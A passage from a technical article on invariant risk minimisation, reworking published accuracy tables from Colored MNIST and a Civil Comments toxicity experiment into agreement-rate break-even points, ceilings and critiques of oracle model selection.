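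ERM's 87.4% is above the 85% ceiling. Chance cannot explain this, because with 50,000 training images the share of agreeing examples varies by only about 0.16 points between colourings. Most likely, the first column gives accuracy on the training images themselves, and the network had memorised some of the flipped labels. If so, the column does not show ID accuracy, which requires held-out images.

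*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) reports held-out accuracy from a similar experiment. On new images from the two training environments, ERM scored 88.5% and 79.7%, an average of 84.1%, just below the ceiling. IRM scored 70.3% and 70.4%. In the reversed environment, ERM scored 16.4% and IRM 69.6%. Compared with ERM, IRM therefore lost 13.75 points in distribution and gained 53.2 out of distribution. Another table in the paper lists ERM at 27.9% in the reversed environment, which would reduce the gain to about 42 points.

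Because the best invariant accuracy is known here, the 13.75-point drop in ID accuracy can be split exactly. Of this drop, 9.1 points were unavoidable, since ERM reached 84.1% and the best invariant accuracy is 75%. The other 4.65 points were avoidable in principle, but most of them have little to do with invariance. Eastwood and colleagues' grey-scale network, which has no colour input, reached only 72.1%, so about 2.9 points reflect the difficulty of learning digits from noisy labels. The search for invariance itself accounts for the remaining loss of under 2 points.

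In the first column of the original table, ERM scores 16.6 points higher than IRM. The difference between their ceilings accounts for 10 of these points, IRM's shortfall from its ceiling for 4.2, and ERM's apparent memorisation for the remaining 2.4. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the grey-scale model outperforms IRM "only slightly", but it is 6.1 points ahead in the test environment.

The figures for IRM also depend on oracle selection. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, 2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the model with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. According to *Fishr* (2021), the search ran for 50 trials and selected a warm-up of 190 steps followed by a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 91,257. Eastwood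 and colleagues also used labelled test images to choose settings, which they call "far from ideal".

Without this help the gain can disappear. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also reports a comparison that selects models by validation accuracy in the training environments. IRMv1 then scored 9.9% in the reversed environment, against 10.0% for ERM. The ceilings predict this result, because the models that follow colour have the highest validation accuracy of those a search produces, so this rule discards the invariant ones.

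### From two accuracies to a break-even rate

Colored MNIST changes only one thing between environments, the mix of agreeing and conflicting examples. The agreeing examples in the test environment look like the agreeing examples in training, and the same is true of the conflicting ones. The accuracy of a fixed classifier is therefore a weighted average of its accuracies on the two groups:

$$A(q) = q\,A_{\text{agree}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{conflict}}.$$

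This is a straight line in $q$, so two points on it determine the rest. If a classifier has accuracy $A_1$ at rate $q_1$ and $A_2$ at rate $q_2$, then

$$A_{\text{agree}} = \frac{(1-q_2)A_1 - (1-q_1)A_2}{q_1-q_2}, \qquad A_{\text{conflict}} = \frac{q_1A_2 - q_2A_1}{q_1-q_2}.$$

Eastwood and colleagues' ERM model had an ID accuracy of 84.1% at $q_1 = 0.85$ and an OOD accuracy of 16.4% at $q_2 = 0.1$, which implies 97.6% accuracy on examples where colour and label agree and 7.4% where they conflict. IRM's accuracies on the same two groups are 70.5% and 69.5%, so IRM hardly used colour.

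They also tested both models at eight other agreement rates, which makes it possible to check the formula:

| Agreement rate | ERM, calculated | ERM, measured | IRM, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 70.6 |
| 0.7 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 70.2 |
| 0.6 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| 0.4 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 70.1 |
| 0.3 | 34.5 | 34.7 | 69.7 |
| 0.2 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 69.8 |
| 0.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 69.4 |

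No calculated value is off by more than 0.4 points.

The break-even agreement rate is where the lines of two classifiers cross. With an ID cost of $K$ and an OOD gain of $G$, it is

$$q^* = q_2 + (q_1 - q_2)\,\frac{G}{G+K}.$$

For perfect classifiers this gives $0.1 + 0.75 \times 65/75 = 0.75$, as expected, since a classifier that follows colour has accuracy $q$ and one that follows shape has accuracy 0.75. For the trained networks the formula gives 0.70, and the measured accuracies are almost equal at that rate. ERM is the better choice in any environment where colour indicates the correct label more than 70% of the time.

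The formula can also show that a table's columns are not comparable. ERM's two figures in the original table imply an impossible 101.5% accuracy on agreeing examples, which supports the conclusion that the first column is not held-out accuracy. An impossible value could also mean that something besides the mix has changed, such as image quality. The same calculation applies to a later experiment with online comments, because it copies the design of Colored MNIST.

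### How the practical version of IRM can fail

Kamath and colleagues use a version of the task small enough to solve by hand to show that non-invariant predictors can pass IRMv1's rescaling test. Each image becomes two bits, $X_1$ for shape and $X_2$ for colour, and the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. With the original noise rates and the squared loss, the relaxed version of IRM that requires the penalty to be exactly zero finds the right rule, which uses only shape.

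They then lower the label noise, so that shape is wrong in 10% of cases, while colour is wrong in 20% and 25% in the two training environments. Shape is now the more reliable feature. Let $a$ be the output when both bits are $+1$ and $b$ the output when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, with the signs reversed when shape is $-1$. If colour is wrong at rate $\beta$, the penalty is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b.$$

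For this to hold at two values of $\beta$, the terms that contain $\beta$ must cancel on their own, which requires $(a-b)\,(0.8(a+b) - 1) = 0$. If $a = b$, the remaining terms give a shared value of 0.8, which is the invariant rule, or 0, which is the constant prediction. If $a + b = 1.25$, they give $a \approx 0.956$ and $b \approx 0.294$, or the same values swapped. These last two predictors depend on colour but still pass the test in every environment.

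Half the mean squared error of each predictor is as follows:

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Training, $\beta = 0.2$ | Training, $\beta = 0.25$ | Test, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed IRM's choice | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Relaxed IRM selects the predictor with the lowest training loss among those with zero penalty, and this predictor relies on colour more than ERM's does. As $\lambda$ grows, IRMv1 moves smoothly from ERM's solution to that of relaxed IRM, so a heavier penalty increases the test loss. Adding training environments does not help if colour is wrong in less than 28% of cases in every one. The first three predictors all follow shape when the bits disagree, so each has 90% accuracy in every environment and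 the failure shows only in the loss.

By the same algebra, the two extra solutions exist for predictors with this symmetry only if shape predicts the wrong label less than about 14.6% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST task, shape is wrong 25% of the time, so these solutions do not exist.

Kamath and colleagues repeated both cases with neural networks on images, using 100 random settings. On the original task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the lower label noise, the two methods did about equally well, so the failure was milder than the theory predicts for exact solutions. The failure was more apparent in a network that processes the grey-scale image and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit version.

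A second failure is a collapse to the constant prediction. With exact probabilities, a rule that uses only shape has zero penalty and a lower risk than the constant, so no value of $\lambda$ would give the constant the lower objective. With sampling noise, the shape rule's penalty is no longer zero. Suppose that the label noise is 24.5% in one training sample and 25.5% in the other. A shape rule that gives its answer a probability of 0.75 then has gradients of about $\pm 0.0055$ under the cross-entropy loss, and a summed penalty of $6 \times 10^{-5}$. Its advantage in summed risk is 0.26, so the constant has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4,300. The published $\lambda$ is roughly twenty times higher.

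With two training environments, a network can still reduce this penalty by using a little colour, and training may not reach the objective's minimum. With three environments, the network may be unable to reduce the penalty this way. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, shifting the noise rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point leaves a constant predictor as relaxed IRM's solution.

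*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* reports this collapse in an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy. When it was too light, the network behaved like ERM, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in the test environment. Starting without a penalty and gradually increasing it brought accuracy above 70% in training and above 60% in the test environment, but the results varied with the random seed, and the programmer decided when to stop by looking at test accuracy.

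Chen and colleagues trace such problems to a conflict between the loss and the penalty. They treat the two as separate objectives and look for Pareto optimal solutions, where improving one objective would worsen another. In Kamath and colleagues' example, the invariant rule is not Pareto optimal, because relaxed IRM's choice also has zero penalty and has a lower loss in both training environments. Changing $\lambda$ or the weights on the environments therefore cannot make IRMv1 prefer the invariant rule.

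Their remedy, Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization (PAIR), adds a third objective, the variance of the loss across training environments. The invariant rule has a loss of 0.18 in both environments, so its variance is zero, while the predictor that relaxed IRM selects has losses of about 0.15 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues prove that in the two-bit setting the penalty and the variance together allow only truly invariant predictors. PAIR first trains with the ordinary loss alone. It then adjusts the weights of the three objectives during training, because fixed weights can miss some Pareto optimal solutions.

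In the reversed environment, PAIR raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from IRMv1's 67.3% to 69.2%, and on the variant with 10% label noise from 76.8% to 83.7%. Most of this improvement seems to come from the variance term, since V-REx, an earlier method that combines this term with the ordinary loss, reached 68.6% and 82.9%.

### Could better training remove the trade-off?

If better objectives and optimisers raise the scores, one might take any observed trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy as a sign that a variant of IRM has not yet found the invariant features. The ceilings make it possible to test this view. Take a classifier that recognises shape and colour perfectly and follows shape in a share $t$ of the images where the two disagree. Its accuracies are

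$$A_{\text{ID}} = 85 - 10t, \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = 10 + 65t.$$

For ID accuracies between 75% and 85%, no classifier based on shape and colour can do better than this line. Each point of ID accuracy given up raises accuracy in the reversed environment by at most 6.5 points. A classifier with an ID accuracy of 80% cannot exceed 42.5% there, however it was trained. The view is therefore wrong on the original task. A method that found the invariant features perfectly would still score 10 points lower in distribution than the best colour-based classifier, and any method that matched that classifier's ID accuracy would still be relying on colour.

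The view is right about the variant with 10% label noise. Shape predicts the label correctly in 90% of the training images and colour in only 77.5%, so the best in-distribution classifier is also the best invariant one, and any trade-off in accuracy is avoidable. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ERM still relied on colour more than its objective requires, scoring only 73.3% in the reversed environment against 86.5% for a grey-scale network.

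The trade-off also depends on which environments are available for training. Chen and colleagues' comparison by validation accuracy holds out each environment in turn. ERM scored 71.0% on the environment with an agreement rate of 0.9 after training on those with rates of 0.8 and 0.1, and 73.4% on the environment with a rate of 0.8 after training on those with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Colour agrees with the label in only 45% and 50% of the pooled training data, respectively, so it is nearly useless and ERM relies on shape without any penalty.

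### Relearning what colour means

An invariant predictor also gives up accuracy in the reversed environment. Colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time there, so a classifier that always chose the other label would score 90%, 15 points more than shape allows. Eastwood and colleagues propose an algorithm, stable feature boosting, that uses the predictions from shape to learn how colour relates to the label in the new environment, without labels from that environment.

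The method first trains a network whose representation has a stable part and an unstable part. A penalty such as IRM's keeps the first part invariant. In a new environment, the stable part assigns each unlabelled image a provisional label, or pseudo-label. A second classifier learns to predict these pseudo-labels from the unstable part, and a correction then allows for the errors in them. If $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the accuracies of the pseudo-labels $\hat Y$ on the two classes, and $X_U$ is the unstable feature, the correction is

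$$P(Y = 1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

In Colored MNIST, the stable part gives its preferred label a probability of 0.75. The method draws pseudo-labels with these probabilities, so each is correct with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. In the reversed environment, 10% of red images have label 1, so the pseudo-label of a red image is 1 with probability $0.1 \times 0.625 + 0.9 \times 0.375 = 0.4$. The correction turns this into $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$, the true value. The algorithm estimates $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ from the stable predictions, so this step needs no true labels either.

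The final prediction adds the log-odds from the two features and subtracts the log-odds of the label itself, which are zero here. For a red image whose shape suggests label 1, the sum is $\ln 3 - \ln 9 = -\ln 3$. The probability of label 1 is then 0.25, so the classifier correctly follows the reversed meaning of red rather than the shape.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that with enough unlabelled data this procedure reaches the best possible classifier for the new environment, under three assumptions:

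- The relation between the stable feature and the label is the same in all environments.
- The stable and unstable features are independent given the label within each environment.
- The stable feature carries at least some information about the label in the new environment.

The stable predictor must also be well calibrated. The paper shows that the second assumption matters by comparing the labels $Y = X_S X_U$ and $Y = X_S(1 - X_U)$, where $X_S$ and $X_U$ are independent bits. Both labels have the same relation to $X_S$ but opposite relations to $X_U$, and unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two cases. The third assumption is weak, because a stable predictor slightly better than chance is enough in the limit, though a weaker predictor needs more unlabelled images.

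On Colored MNIST, stable feature boosting scored 88.1% in the reversed environment, compared with 70.6% for its stable part alone and 89.9% for a network trained on labelled images from that environment. On new images from the two training environments, it scored 90.5% and 79.8%, an average of 85.15%. This matches the maximum for any classifier, so invariance no longer reduced ID accuracy. Where colour carried little information, the method did slightly worse than IRM, scoring 69.2% to IRM's 69.9% at an agreement rate of 0.5 and 68.4% to 70.1% at 0.4.

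The correction contributed a good part of the gain. In a separate comparison, accuracy in the reversed environment was 78.0% with plain pseudo-labels and 83.4% with the correction. Calibrating the stable predictor and repeating the procedure for five rounds raised it to 88.7%. Pseudo-labels from ERM, by contrast, reinforced its mistakes. When Eastwood and colleagues used them to update all of ERM's layers, its accuracy in the reversed environment fell from 16.4% to 9.9%.

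Shape and colour in Colored MNIST are independent given the label by construction, but in natural data they may not be. Eastwood and colleagues therefore also tested the method on a synthetic dataset in which the stable feature directly influences the unstable one, which violates the second assumption. The method still reached 88.6%, against 69.6% for IRM. They suggest that the violation may have been too weak in the test environment to do much harm, or that some milder condition is enough.

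## Toxic comments about four groups: reading the accuracy table

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) builds a close text version of Colored MNIST. It replaces the digits with online comments and the colour with the mention of a demographic group, and the classifier has to predict whether a comment is toxic. The workshop paper is a small study, and its models were simple even in 2020. It is still worth reading closely because it lists in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for four sensitive attributes, and its design makes it possible to work out what each number implies.

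*UNMASK* (2026) reports that the problem persists in classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, which still rely on mentions of race and religion when they classify comments from the same collection. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) addresses the same concern using 56 large language models and 2,000 of these comments, half of which mention Black people and half White people.

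### From news sites to three environments

The comments come from Civil Comments, a plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. When the company behind the plugin closed, it released its archive of comments, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had crowd workers label them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters judged the toxicity of 1.8 million comments, where "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. For 450,000 of these comments, raters also marked which groups the text refers to.

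Adragna and colleagues used these 450,000 comments. They counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as about a group if its score for that group was above zero, which takes only one rater. The four groups are Black, Muslim, LGBTQ (which merges five of the dataset's labels for sexual orientation and gender) and NeuroDiv (which merges mental illness with intellectual or learning disability). They left out comments about more than one of these groups.

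In the raw data, about 28% of the comments about Black people are toxic, compared with 11% of comments overall. Most comments about the group are still harmless, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) finds the same for every identity in its version of the dataset. To get the structure of Colored MNIST, Adragna and colleagues had to resample. In each of their environments, half of the comments are toxic and half are about the group. An agreeing comment is either toxic and about the group, or non-toxic and not about it. The agreement rate is 0.8 and 0.9 in the two training environments and 0.1 in the test environment. Per 1,000 comments, that gives:

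| Type of comment | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, about the group | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Non-toxic, not about the group | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Toxic, not about the group | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Non-toxic, about the group | 100 | 50 | 450 |

Sentence-BERT, a pre-trained network, turned each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A logistic regression then predicted toxicity from the embedding. Adragna and colleagues trained two versions of this regression that differed only in their objective, ERM or IRMv1. They chose a simple classifier because they argued that models with little capacity learn strong spurious correlations more readily and so have more to gain from the invariance penalty. This choice somewhat favours IRM.

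They trained on 80% of each training environment and measured ID accuracy on the remaining 20% of both environments, where the agreement rate averages 0.85. The first column is therefore held-out accuracy, which the first column of the original Colored MNIST table probably was not. OOD accuracy is measured on the whole test environment.

This task is harder than classifying coloured digits for two reasons. First, a network can read colour directly from the pixels, but it has to infer which group a comment refers to, because the wording varies widely. Second, the label noise is natural. Adragna and colleagues added none because people already disagree about toxicity, but they point to evidence that annotators more readily mark comments involving minorities as toxic. The relation between a comment's content and its label may therefore depend on the group, so an exactly invariant text feature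 might not exist.

### Four rows

These are the published accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs. The last two columns are simple subtractions.

| Attribute | ERM, ID | IRM, ID | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD | ID cost | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 ± 1.0 | 80.6 ± 1.7 | 48.2 ± 1.3 | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Muslim | 84.7 ± 0.7 | 81.1 ± 1.3 | 48.6 ± 0.8 | 57.0 ± 2.3 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
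| LGBTQ | 84.4 ± 0.6 | 78.7 ± 4.0 | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 60.5 ± 3.3 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| NeuroDiv | 83.0 ± 1.1 | 80.3 ± 1.4 | 63.0 ± 1.0 | 62.5 ± 2.2 | 2.7 | −0.5 |

For comments about Black people, IRM's accuracy was 4.7 points lower than ERM's in distribution and about twice that much higher out of distribution. ERM's 48.2% accuracy in the test environment is slightly worse than tossing a coin. The results for comments about Muslims are similar, with a slightly better ratio of gain to loss.

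The LGBTQ row is different because the invariant predictor loses more accuracy on the training mix than it gains on the reversed mix, so someone who expected to meet the two mixes equally often would do better with ERM. For NeuroDiv, ERM has the higher average in both columns, although its half-point lead in the second is too small to mean anything.

Down the table, ERM's OOD accuracy rises from 48.2% to 63.0% while IRM's gain shrinks to nothing. ERM evidently relied less on the attribute in the lower rows, so IRM had less to correct. One plausible reason is that comments about mental illness or learning disabilities probably have less distinctive wording than comments about Muslims, which would make the attribute harder to recover from an embedding. Adragna and colleagues suggest that, across the whole table, ERM had to use other features because the attribute was hard to infer, but they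 do not apply this explanation to the differences between rows.

### The 85% and the 80%

ERM scored between 83.0% and 85.3% in distribution by combining an imperfect guess at the attribute with other information in the text. A classifier that knew the attribute and used nothing else would score 85% in distribution but 10% out of distribution. ERM's out-of-distribution scores are 38 to 53 points above that 10%, so it cannot have relied on the attribute alone.

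Unlike with the coloured digits, the best classifier with access to both the wording and the attribute would exceed 85% accuracy here, because some comments are much easier to label from their wording than others. If the wording of a comment makes it 95% likely to be toxic, the classifier should follow the wording over an attribute that is right 85% of the time.

The other benchmark is an estimate of the accuracy a perfectly invariant predictor could reach. For coloured digits, one can get this estimate by training on grey-scale images, but removing the group from a comment about Muslims would change its toxicity. Adragna and colleagues instead trained a logistic regression on about 26,000 comments that mention no group, half of them toxic. It reached 80.3% accuracy on held-out comments, which they call a heuristic upper bound.

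IRM's OOD scores are 18 to 23 points below that bound. Its ID scores, between 78.7% and 81.1%, are almost exactly at the bound, but only by coincidence. A perfectly invariant predictor at the bound would score 80.3% in both columns. For the Black group, that would be 5.0 points below ERM in distribution and 32.1 points above it out of distribution. IRM was 4.7 points below and 9.9 above, so it had nearly the full loss in distribution but less than a third of the possible gain out of distribution. It had about a quarter of the possible gain for the Muslim group and a fifth for the LGBTQ group.

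The bound is probably too generous. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) compared 16 classifiers in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*. The ones they examined group by group were worse at separating toxic from harmless comments when the comments were about Black, Muslim, gay or White people. Half of the comments in Adragna and colleagues' environments are about the group in question, so a perfectly invariant predictor might reach only, say, 75%. It would then unavoidably lose 10.3 points of ID accuracy for the Black group. IRM's actual loss of 4.7 points would be less than half of that, most likely because IRM was still using the attribute.

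### How far apart the columns should be

A predictor whose accuracy does not depend on the attribute scores the same in both columns. IRM reduced the difference between the columns from ERM's 37.1 points to 22.5 for Black, from 36.1 to 24.1 for Muslim, from 28.7 to 18.2 for LGBTQ, and from 20.0 to 17.8 for NeuroDiv. That is a reduction of about a third for the first three groups and a tenth for the last. IRM's two accuracies were within a point of each other in Eastwood and colleagues' run of Colored MNIST.

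Makar and D'Amour, in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, connect this kind of stability with a fairness criterion called separation, under which predictions may depend on the attribute only through the true label. In the balanced design used here, separation makes the two columns equal, but the columns can also be equal without it. A classifier that produces more false alarms and more misses on comments about the group violates separation, but its columns are still equal if both increase by the same amount.

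A gap between the columns is not conclusive either. If toxic comments about a group tend to be cruder than other toxic comments, they are easier to recognise, and a classifier that used only crudeness would score higher on agreeing comments. This may explain some of the gap, particularly for NeuroDiv, where ERM and IRM have nearly the same gap. It cannot explain why IRM's gap is so much smaller than ERM's in the other rows. That must come from a difference in what the two models use.

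IRM removed much less of the dependence here than in Colored MNIST, although the training environments had the same agreement rates. Part of the reason may be that an attribute that is hard to infer also makes the environments look more alike. Suppose a model can tell from the embedding whether a comment is about the group 80% of the time. Its guess then matches the label in $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of cases in the first training environment and 74% in the second, so the difference that IRM has to detect shrinks from 10 points to 6. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM can work only if such differences exist, and Zhou and colleagues advise measuring them before blaming a failure on the optimiser or the algorithm.

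### Agreeing and conflicting comments

The agreement-rate formula from Colored MNIST applies here because the resampling changes only the proportions in the first table above. In every environment, half of the agreeing comments and half of the conflicting comments are toxic. If the sampling within each of the four types was random, the agreeing comments in the test environment come from the same distribution as those in training. The accuracy of a fixed classifier is then a linear function of the agreement rate, and so is the average over ten runs. The group accuracies and break-even rates that follow are new calculations from the table by Adragna and colleagues, who do not report them.

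For ERM in the Black row, the two accuracies give

$$A_{\text{agree}} = \frac{0.9 \times 85.3 - 0.15 \times 48.2}{0.75} = 92.7, \qquad A_{\text{conflict}} = \frac{0.85 \times 48.2 - 0.1 \times 85.3}{0.75} = 43.3.$$

The same step for IRM gives 85.1 and 55.1. With an ID cost of 4.7 and an OOD gain of 9.9, the break-even agreement rate is

$$q^* = 0.1 + 0.75 \times \frac{9.9}{9.9 + 4.7} = 0.61.$$

ERM's 48.2% in the test environment, which looked like guessing, turns out to be an average of very good and rather poor performance. The full set, with the accuracy each model would have if the attribute and the label were unrelated ($q = 0.5$), is:

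| Attribute | ERM, agreeing | ERM, conflicting | IRM, agreeing | IRM, conflicting | Break-even rate | ERM at $q = 0.5$ | IRM at $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 92.7 | 43.3 | 85.1 | 55.1 | 0.61 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Muslim | 91.9 | 43.8 | 85.9 | 53.8 | 0.63 | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| LGBTQ | 90.1 | 51.9 | 82.3 | 58.1 | 0.44 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| NeuroDiv | 87.0 | 60.3 | 83.9 | 60.1 | none | 73.7 | 72.0 |

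We can check these numbers against a fairness measure that Adragna and colleagues computed from the test comments alone. In this design, the measure should equal the difference between the agreeing and conflicting accuracies. For the Black group, the differences are 49.5 points for ERM and 30.0 for IRM, and the published values are 49.6 and 29.8.

IRM is the better choice for the Black and Muslim groups when the agreement rate is below roughly 0.6. For LGBTQ, the rate must be below 0.44, which means mentions of the group must appear in harmless comments more often than in toxic ones. For NeuroDiv, the formula puts the crossing point below zero, so ERM is ahead at every possible rate, though its lead is only 0.2 points at a rate of zero.

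The last two columns of the table separate the effect of relying less on the attribute from the effect of losing other information about toxicity, which the original accuracies combine. At $q = 0.5$ the attribute carries no information about the label, so relying on it only adds mistakes. Relying on it less should therefore raise accuracy, as it did for Black and Muslim by about two points. For LGBTQ and NeuroDiv, IRM is less accurate than ERM at this rate, so it must also have lost some useful information about toxicity. The part of its drop in ID accuracy caused by that loss was avoidable.

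### The association in the raw comments

An agreement rate of 0.85 is a very strong correlation for this subject. We can compare it with the raw data using the odds ratio, which does not change when the sample is rebalanced. The odds that a comment about Black people is toxic are $0.28/0.72 \approx 0.39$, and the odds for comments overall are $0.11/0.89 \approx 0.12$, a ratio of about 3. In a balanced sample with agreement rate $q$, the odds ratio is $(q/(1-q))^2$, which is 16 in the first training environment and 81 in the second. The raw data's ratio of about 3 corresponds to an agreement rate of only 0.64.

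That is just above the break-even rate for Black. On a balanced sample in which the association was as strong as in the raw comments, these two models would be practically tied, with ERM ahead by about half a point. IRM would do better only where the association was weaker than on the news sites. This rough calculation keeps the trained models fixed, but an ERM model trained at an agreement rate of 0.64 would rely less on the attribute.

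Adragna and colleagues present the engineered environments as a proof of concept and suggest that the sub-forums of a site such as Reddit could replace them. Topics and opinions differ between sub-forums, so the link between a group and toxicity should vary too, and IRM might learn to ignore it. However, Choraria and colleagues expect hate-speech detection to get worse if an invariant predictor discards expressions that are informative within one ethnic community's forum but mean something else outside it.

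### Did in-distribution performance stay "good"?

Adragna and colleagues summarise the table by writing that IRM outperforms ERM out of distribution "while maintaining good InD performance" for all attributes except NeuroDiv. In the text they call the in-distribution performance comparable, within 3 to 6 points. The arithmetic is right, and about 80% on a balanced task is a respectable score for a logistic regression.

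"Maintaining" is harder to defend, because IRM made more in-distribution mistakes than ERM for all four groups. In the Black row, ERM misclassified 14.7% of held-out comments and IRM 19.4%, about a third more. The increase is 37% for LGBTQ, 24% for Muslim and 16% for NeuroDiv. Out of distribution, IRM reduced mistakes by smaller proportions, 19% for Black, 16% for Muslim and 11% for LGBTQ. The exception for NeuroDiv is also confusing, since that row lacks the OOD gain but has the smallest loss of ID accuracy of the four.

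More importantly, IRM kept part of its ID accuracy by relying on the correlation it was supposed to drop. For Black, it was right on 85.1% of agreeing comments and 55.1% of conflicting ones, which averages to 80.6% in a training mix with 85% agreeing comments. If it had ignored the attribute and scored its $q = 0.5$ accuracy of about 70% on both, its ID accuracy would also have been about 70%. The correlation therefore accounts for about ten points of the "good" performance in the first column. The phrase "good" performance would fit a different result, in which the invariant features were nearly sufficient by themselves.

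### What the standard deviations cover

If we treat the ten runs as independent, the standard error of the OOD gain is $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 2.7^2}/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.9$ points for Black and 1.1 for LGBTQ. The gains of 9.9 and 4.8 points are both more than four standard errors above zero. The LGBTQ break-even rate has a standard error of about 0.06, so we cannot tell from these data whether IRM is really worse at $q = 0.5$.

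The runs are unlikely to be independent, because they all use the same collection of comments. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb for repeated random splits of one dataset. If each split holds out a fifth of the data, averaging ten splits cuts the variance to 28% of a single split's, compared with 10% if the splits were independent. In the paper's own experiments, extra splits helped more than the rule predicts. Even if the rule held exactly, the standard errors above would grow only by a factor of about 1.7. The Black and Muslim gains would still be secure, and the LGBTQ gain would be about 2.6 standard errors above zero.

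Adragna and colleagues do not specify what changed from run to run. This matters because some sources of variation are larger than others. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues found in five case studies that the choice of data caused the most variation, while training's random starting point usually contributed less than half as much (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). A regularised logistic regression trained with the ERM objective has a single best solution, so the starting point should hardly affect it. Yet ERM's accuracies vary by about a point, which suggests that each run drew or split the comments anew.

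IRM's accuracy varies more than ERM's in every row, most of all for the LGBTQ group, where the standard deviation of in-distribution accuracy is 4.0 points for IRM and 0.6 for ERM. This matters to anyone who trains one model and deploys it. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend asking how likely one method is to beat the other in a single run. If the accuracies follow normal distributions and the two methods' runs are independent, IRM beats ERM out of distribution almost every time for the Black group, about 92% of the time for the LGBTQ group and 42% of the time for the NeuroDiv group.

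### Fifty settings and a look at the test environment

The standard deviations also exclude variation from the choice of hyperparameters, which in Bouthillier and colleagues' tests was about as large as the variation from the initial weights. Adragna and colleagues drew 50 random settings for each method and discarded those that overfitted, defined as a gap of more than 0.05 between the training loss and the loss on held-out data from the training environments. From the rest, they chose the setting with the highest combined ID and OOD accuracy, averaged over five trials. The filter is mainly for ERM, because a model that has memorised its training comments may guess at random in the reversed environment and score 50%, far above the 10% it would get by following the attribute. Without the filter, selecting for OOD accuracy could therefore favour a useless model.

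Adragna and colleagues acknowledge that this is oracle selection. They justify it by the fixed number of settings and the precedent of Colored MNIST. Their version is fairer than the original because ERM went through the same search. But both columns report accuracy on environments that were also used to choose the settings, and a practitioner would have no labelled comments from the reversed environment. Choosing by ID accuracy alone would probably have favoured models that rely more on the attribute, as it did in Chen and colleagues' comparison on coloured digits.

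If "combined" means a plain average, then by the straight-line formula, the average of the accuracies at rates 0.85 and 0.1 is the accuracy at 0.475. The settings were therefore chosen for accuracy at a rate where the attribute is almost unrelated to toxicity. At that rate, IRM beat ERM by 2.6 points for Black and 2.4 for Muslim, but lost by about 0.5 for LGBTQ and 1.6 for NeuroDiv, even though its settings had been chosen by this measure.

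The invariant predictor could come second because the search did not include ERM as a special case. The penalty weight $\lambda$ ranged from 100 to 1,000,000, and Adragna and colleagues describe the draws as uniform. If so, only about one draw in a hundred falls below 10,000, and a set of 50 draws has about a 40% chance of including any such value. Almost all the penalties tried were therefore very heavy, and on coloured digits such penalties can push a model towards a constant prediction. Spreading the draws evenly over the orders of magnitude might have produced a better compromise for LGBTQ and NeuroDiv.

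A later experiment suggests that the advantage depends on the set-up. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) also built two training environments from Civil Comments with Black identity as the attribute, but it extracted features with a different language model, DistilBERT, and judged the methods by worst-group accuracy. ERM was competitive with IRM in this experiment, with or without added label noise.

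## The same experiment's fairness gaps and the feature the model relied on

Adragna and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether invariant training makes a toxicity classifier fairer, so they also computed two fairness measures for the same models on the reversed test set. The equalised odds distance gives largely the same information as the accuracy table, in different units. The demographic parity distance is easy to misread on this test set. They also ran two further experiments to look for the features that the invariant model had learned.

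### Two distances

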